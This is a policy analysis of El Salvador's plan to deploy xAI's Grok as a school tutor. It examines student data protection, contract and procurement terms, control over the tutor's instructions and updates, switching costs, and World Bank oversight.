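If schools used ordinary consumer accounts to save time, students could have much less protection than under xAI's business terms. xAI's consumer *Terms of Service* from February 2025 gave the company an irrevocable and perpetual right to use people's content, including for new products. xAI has since replaced that version.

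Neither party has said publicly who holds the students' records. The closest they have come is promising "governance, auditing, and safety frameworks". Digital Watch's *El Salvador partners with xAI on nationwide AI education plan* noted that the deal had raised questions about data protection, and reported that xAI would develop local safety standards and explore offline use. An offline model running on a computer in the school would best address several of these concerns, because students' conversations would not need to leave the building, but it would have to be much smaller than the Grok that Musk promised.

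### Salvadoran law

The Legislative Assembly passed a personal data law and a cybersecurity law in November 2024. The data law covers public bodies as well as companies. It generally requires informed consent and gives people the right to see, correct, delete and transfer their data. For the tutors, it should require the ministry to tell families what the software records and why, and to let them see those records. It should also require the ministry to ensure that data is properly protected before sending it abroad, which matters because xAI's standard addendum allows processing in the United States and other countries. The cybersecurity law adds duties to secure government systems and report attacks on them.

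Parents or guardians have to consent on behalf of young children. But data protection laws usually let public bodies skip consent when they need the data for their legal duties, and the Salvadoran law appears to follow that pattern. Teaching is plainly one of the ministry's duties, but it would have a much weaker case for skipping consent to produce datasets for other countries' classrooms, which is not. No consent form for the Grok project appears to be public. Consent would mean little if children whose parents refused had to sit idle while the rest of the class used the tutor.

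The weakness is enforcement. The State Cybersecurity Agency, which the cybersecurity law created, enforces both laws, and the president appoints its director. To act against the ministry over Grok, the director would have to fault a project that the president announced in person. A director might do so over a serious leak, but probably not over a vague consent form. The agency is not known to have examined the school tutors.

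A third law, from February 2025, promotes AI and aims to attract developers. It created the National Agency for Artificial Intelligence (ANIA), which promised a locally developed tutor that August. The law does not appear to require that a tutor be tested before children use it. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, treats software that evaluates students' learning as high-risk and requires it to be tested and documented.

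Officials present the light rules as a deliberate choice, as the director of the National Bitcoin Office did in the "AI Sandbox" boast reported by Global Voices. The policy is coherent for adults who can decline to use a product, but it is harder to defend for seven-year-olds, who have to attend school.

The *Diagnóstico de Preparación Digital en El Salvador 2024-2025* (2025), which the UN Development Programme prepared with the president's innovation office, counts access to public information as part of data protection. This is sensible, because a parent can't exercise a right over records without knowing that they exist and who has them.

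### The contract and the Assembly

No tender, award notice or signed contract for the Grok project appears to be public. The press does not seem to have reported any request for the contract under the access to information law, though journalists or lawyers may have filed requests without publicising them.

If Grok is free, the government may not have had to hold a tender, since procurement rules mainly govern spending. Skipping one would then be legal but still unsatisfactory, because a competition would have made xAI, OpenAI, Google and others state in writing what they would do with children's data. The ministry could have chosen between them on that basis even if every company had offered its product for free.

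Since September 2026, special rules reported by Alegria have made it easier for the government to spend money on such projects. ANIA decides by resolution which AI initiatives count as a "National Project", and the state can then contract for them directly under certain conditions. The rules cover purchase, operation, maintenance, upgrades and expansion, and projects already under way are eligible. The Grok project could therefore start as a gift and become a paid contract without competitive bidding. Nothing public shows that ANIA has given it this status.

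ANIA promotes AI, planned a tutor of its own, and now decides which projects may avoid a tender. It could favour its own tutor over Grok, or approve Grok with little scrutiny because the president wants it.

The Assembly voted on the World Bank loan because the constitution requires its approval for public borrowing. A partnership with a company needs no such vote if it involves no debt, and the Assembly appears not to have debated the xAI agreement. In 2023, however, it passed a special law to carry out the government's agreement with Google. A vote on xAI would hardly have been close, since Bukele's party and its allies hold nearly all the seats, but it would have put a text on the record for the few opposition deputies and the press to read.

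The confidentiality clause in xAI's standard terms is not much of an obstacle to publication. It allows disclosure that the law requires, after notice to the company. The government could also publish with xAI's consent, which it can request at any time.

### Who can change what students are told

The ministry sets the curriculum and decides which textbooks the tutor may draw on, but even a simple rule, such as the ban on inclusive language, is harder to apply to a tutor than to a textbook. An editor can apply the ban to a textbook in an afternoon. For the tutor, the developers have to instruct the language model to avoid forms such as "niñe", and probably add a filter, because models tend to copy the user's style. They also have to decide what happens when a child uses the word. The tutor could ignore it, correct it as a spelling mistake, explain that the ministry doesn't allow it, or report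 it to the teacher. These responses would treat a 13-year-old very differently, and a programmer in another country might end up choosing between them.

xAI can change the lessons by updating Grok, and its standard terms contain no promise to keep an old version running. They do allow the company to block particular questions or replies without notice if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking its usage policy, which it can update. A filter meant to stop sexual material could easily block a biology lesson on puberty. Schools would notice that quickly. A slightly worse explanation of long division might go unnoticed for a year.

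The ministry could guard against this by keeping a bank of, say, 1,000 questions from its own textbooks, with answers approved by Salvadoran teachers. Before each update, it would ask the old and new versions of Grok these questions and have teachers read the replies that differ. If the old version made 10 mistakes and the new one made 30, the ministry would refuse the update. This test is cheap, but it works only if the contract lets the ministry refuse updates and the old version stays available while xAI fixes the new one.

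Whoever writes the tutor's standing instructions has more day-to-day influence than Bukele or Musk. That could be an employee of xAI, Kira, I Hate Flying Bugs or the ministry. Teachers could check the instructions better than anyone because they know what the class has already covered, but no public document gives them access.

### The cost of leaving

El Salvador could probably leave Grok without great expense if it prepared in advance. One paid day of retraining for 46,000 teachers, at an illustrative $45 each, would cost about $2 million. Suppose that moving the records, rewriting the instructions and testing a replacement brought the total to $10 million, and that a rival charged $12 million a year. Switching would then cost $46 million over three years, so xAI could charge up to about $15 million a year, over a quarter more than the rival, before leaving became cheaper. That premium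 would be significant, but small compared with the cost of the school reform.

If the ministry lost the students' records, a new tutor could still find each child's level in mathematics and reading with a diagnostic test of about an hour in each subject. But the ministry would lose the long history of how each child learned and any chance of studying whether the original tutor worked. It should therefore keep its own copy of the records, as much for evaluation as for bargaining.

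The timing of a withdrawal is a bigger risk than price. Under xAI's standard terms, either side can end the contract on 30 days' notice, and the company can suspend the service sooner for breaches or security problems. A refund of unused fees would not help much, because the product is free. If xAI withdrew in May, the schools would have to finish the year without the tutor or rush to replace it. This would do the most harm to the one-teacher schools that depend on it most heavily.

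The standard terms also forbid customers from using Grok's replies to train other AI systems unless the order form allows it. This would matter a great deal to ANIA, because several years of tutoring conversations in Salvadoran Spanish would be excellent training material for a national model. The country could legally own those conversations and still be unable to train a model on them.

A sale of xAI would not end the contract. Either party can transfer it to a buyer of its business without the other's consent, so El Salvador might end up dealing with a company it did not choose.

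The best protection would be a second supplier in regular use. At the illustrative price of a dollar a month, running another model in one school in 20 would cost about $600,000 a year. The ministry could compare the two models' results, and it would know it could switch because it would already be using both. El Salvador may already have some of this protection because three companies are involved, but if Kira and I Hate Flying Bugs both depend on Grok for their text, the country still has only one model.

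The political obstacle to replacing Grok may be greater than any of these. Bukele announced the project with Musk, and switching to another tutor would mean admitting that Grok had disappointed. A minister who found a better and cheaper one might hesitate to propose it.

### The World Bank's checks

The strongest formal checks outside the president's control come from the lenders. For AprendES, the Early Warning System lists a loan agreement, a progress report and a final environmental and social systems assessment. It gives the programme a risk rating of B, which conventionally means limited and manageable harm. The assessment for this kind of loan examines whether the country's own institutions can prevent harm. It mostly covers matters such as building waste, workers' safety and the treatment of vulnerable groups, so it is not well suited to a chatbot's conversations with children.

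These documents cover xAI's software only if Grok is part of the programme that the loan supports. The Bank's payments depend partly on the effective use of technology. If log-ins to a platform running on Grok count towards those payments, the Bank has good reason to ask about Grok's safety and data handling, even if xAI receives none of the loan. If Grok runs separately and for free, the Bank may have no say over it. Neither the Bank nor the ministry appears to have said publicly which is the case, so it isn't safe to assume that the Bank has vetted Grok.

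People who believe that a Bank-financed project has harmed them can complain to its Inspection Panel, which investigates whether the Bank followed its own policies. The panel can't order the ministry to delete a child's records or make xAI change a filter. Parents would also first have to connect the harm to AprendES, which would be difficult if they don't know which company's model their child was using. A finding against the Bank could still lead it to press the ministry, which would have to listen because the Bank has half a billion dollars at stake.

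The Bank's procedure for requesting documents may be more useful. Anyone can open an account and ask for information about the programme. The reports used to verify payments might show which platforms the schools use and how the ministry counts their users. A lender's documents have revealed problems before. An audit sent to the Central American Bank for Economic Integration, which had financed part of the wider effort to put computers in schools, found gaps in the ministry's device records.
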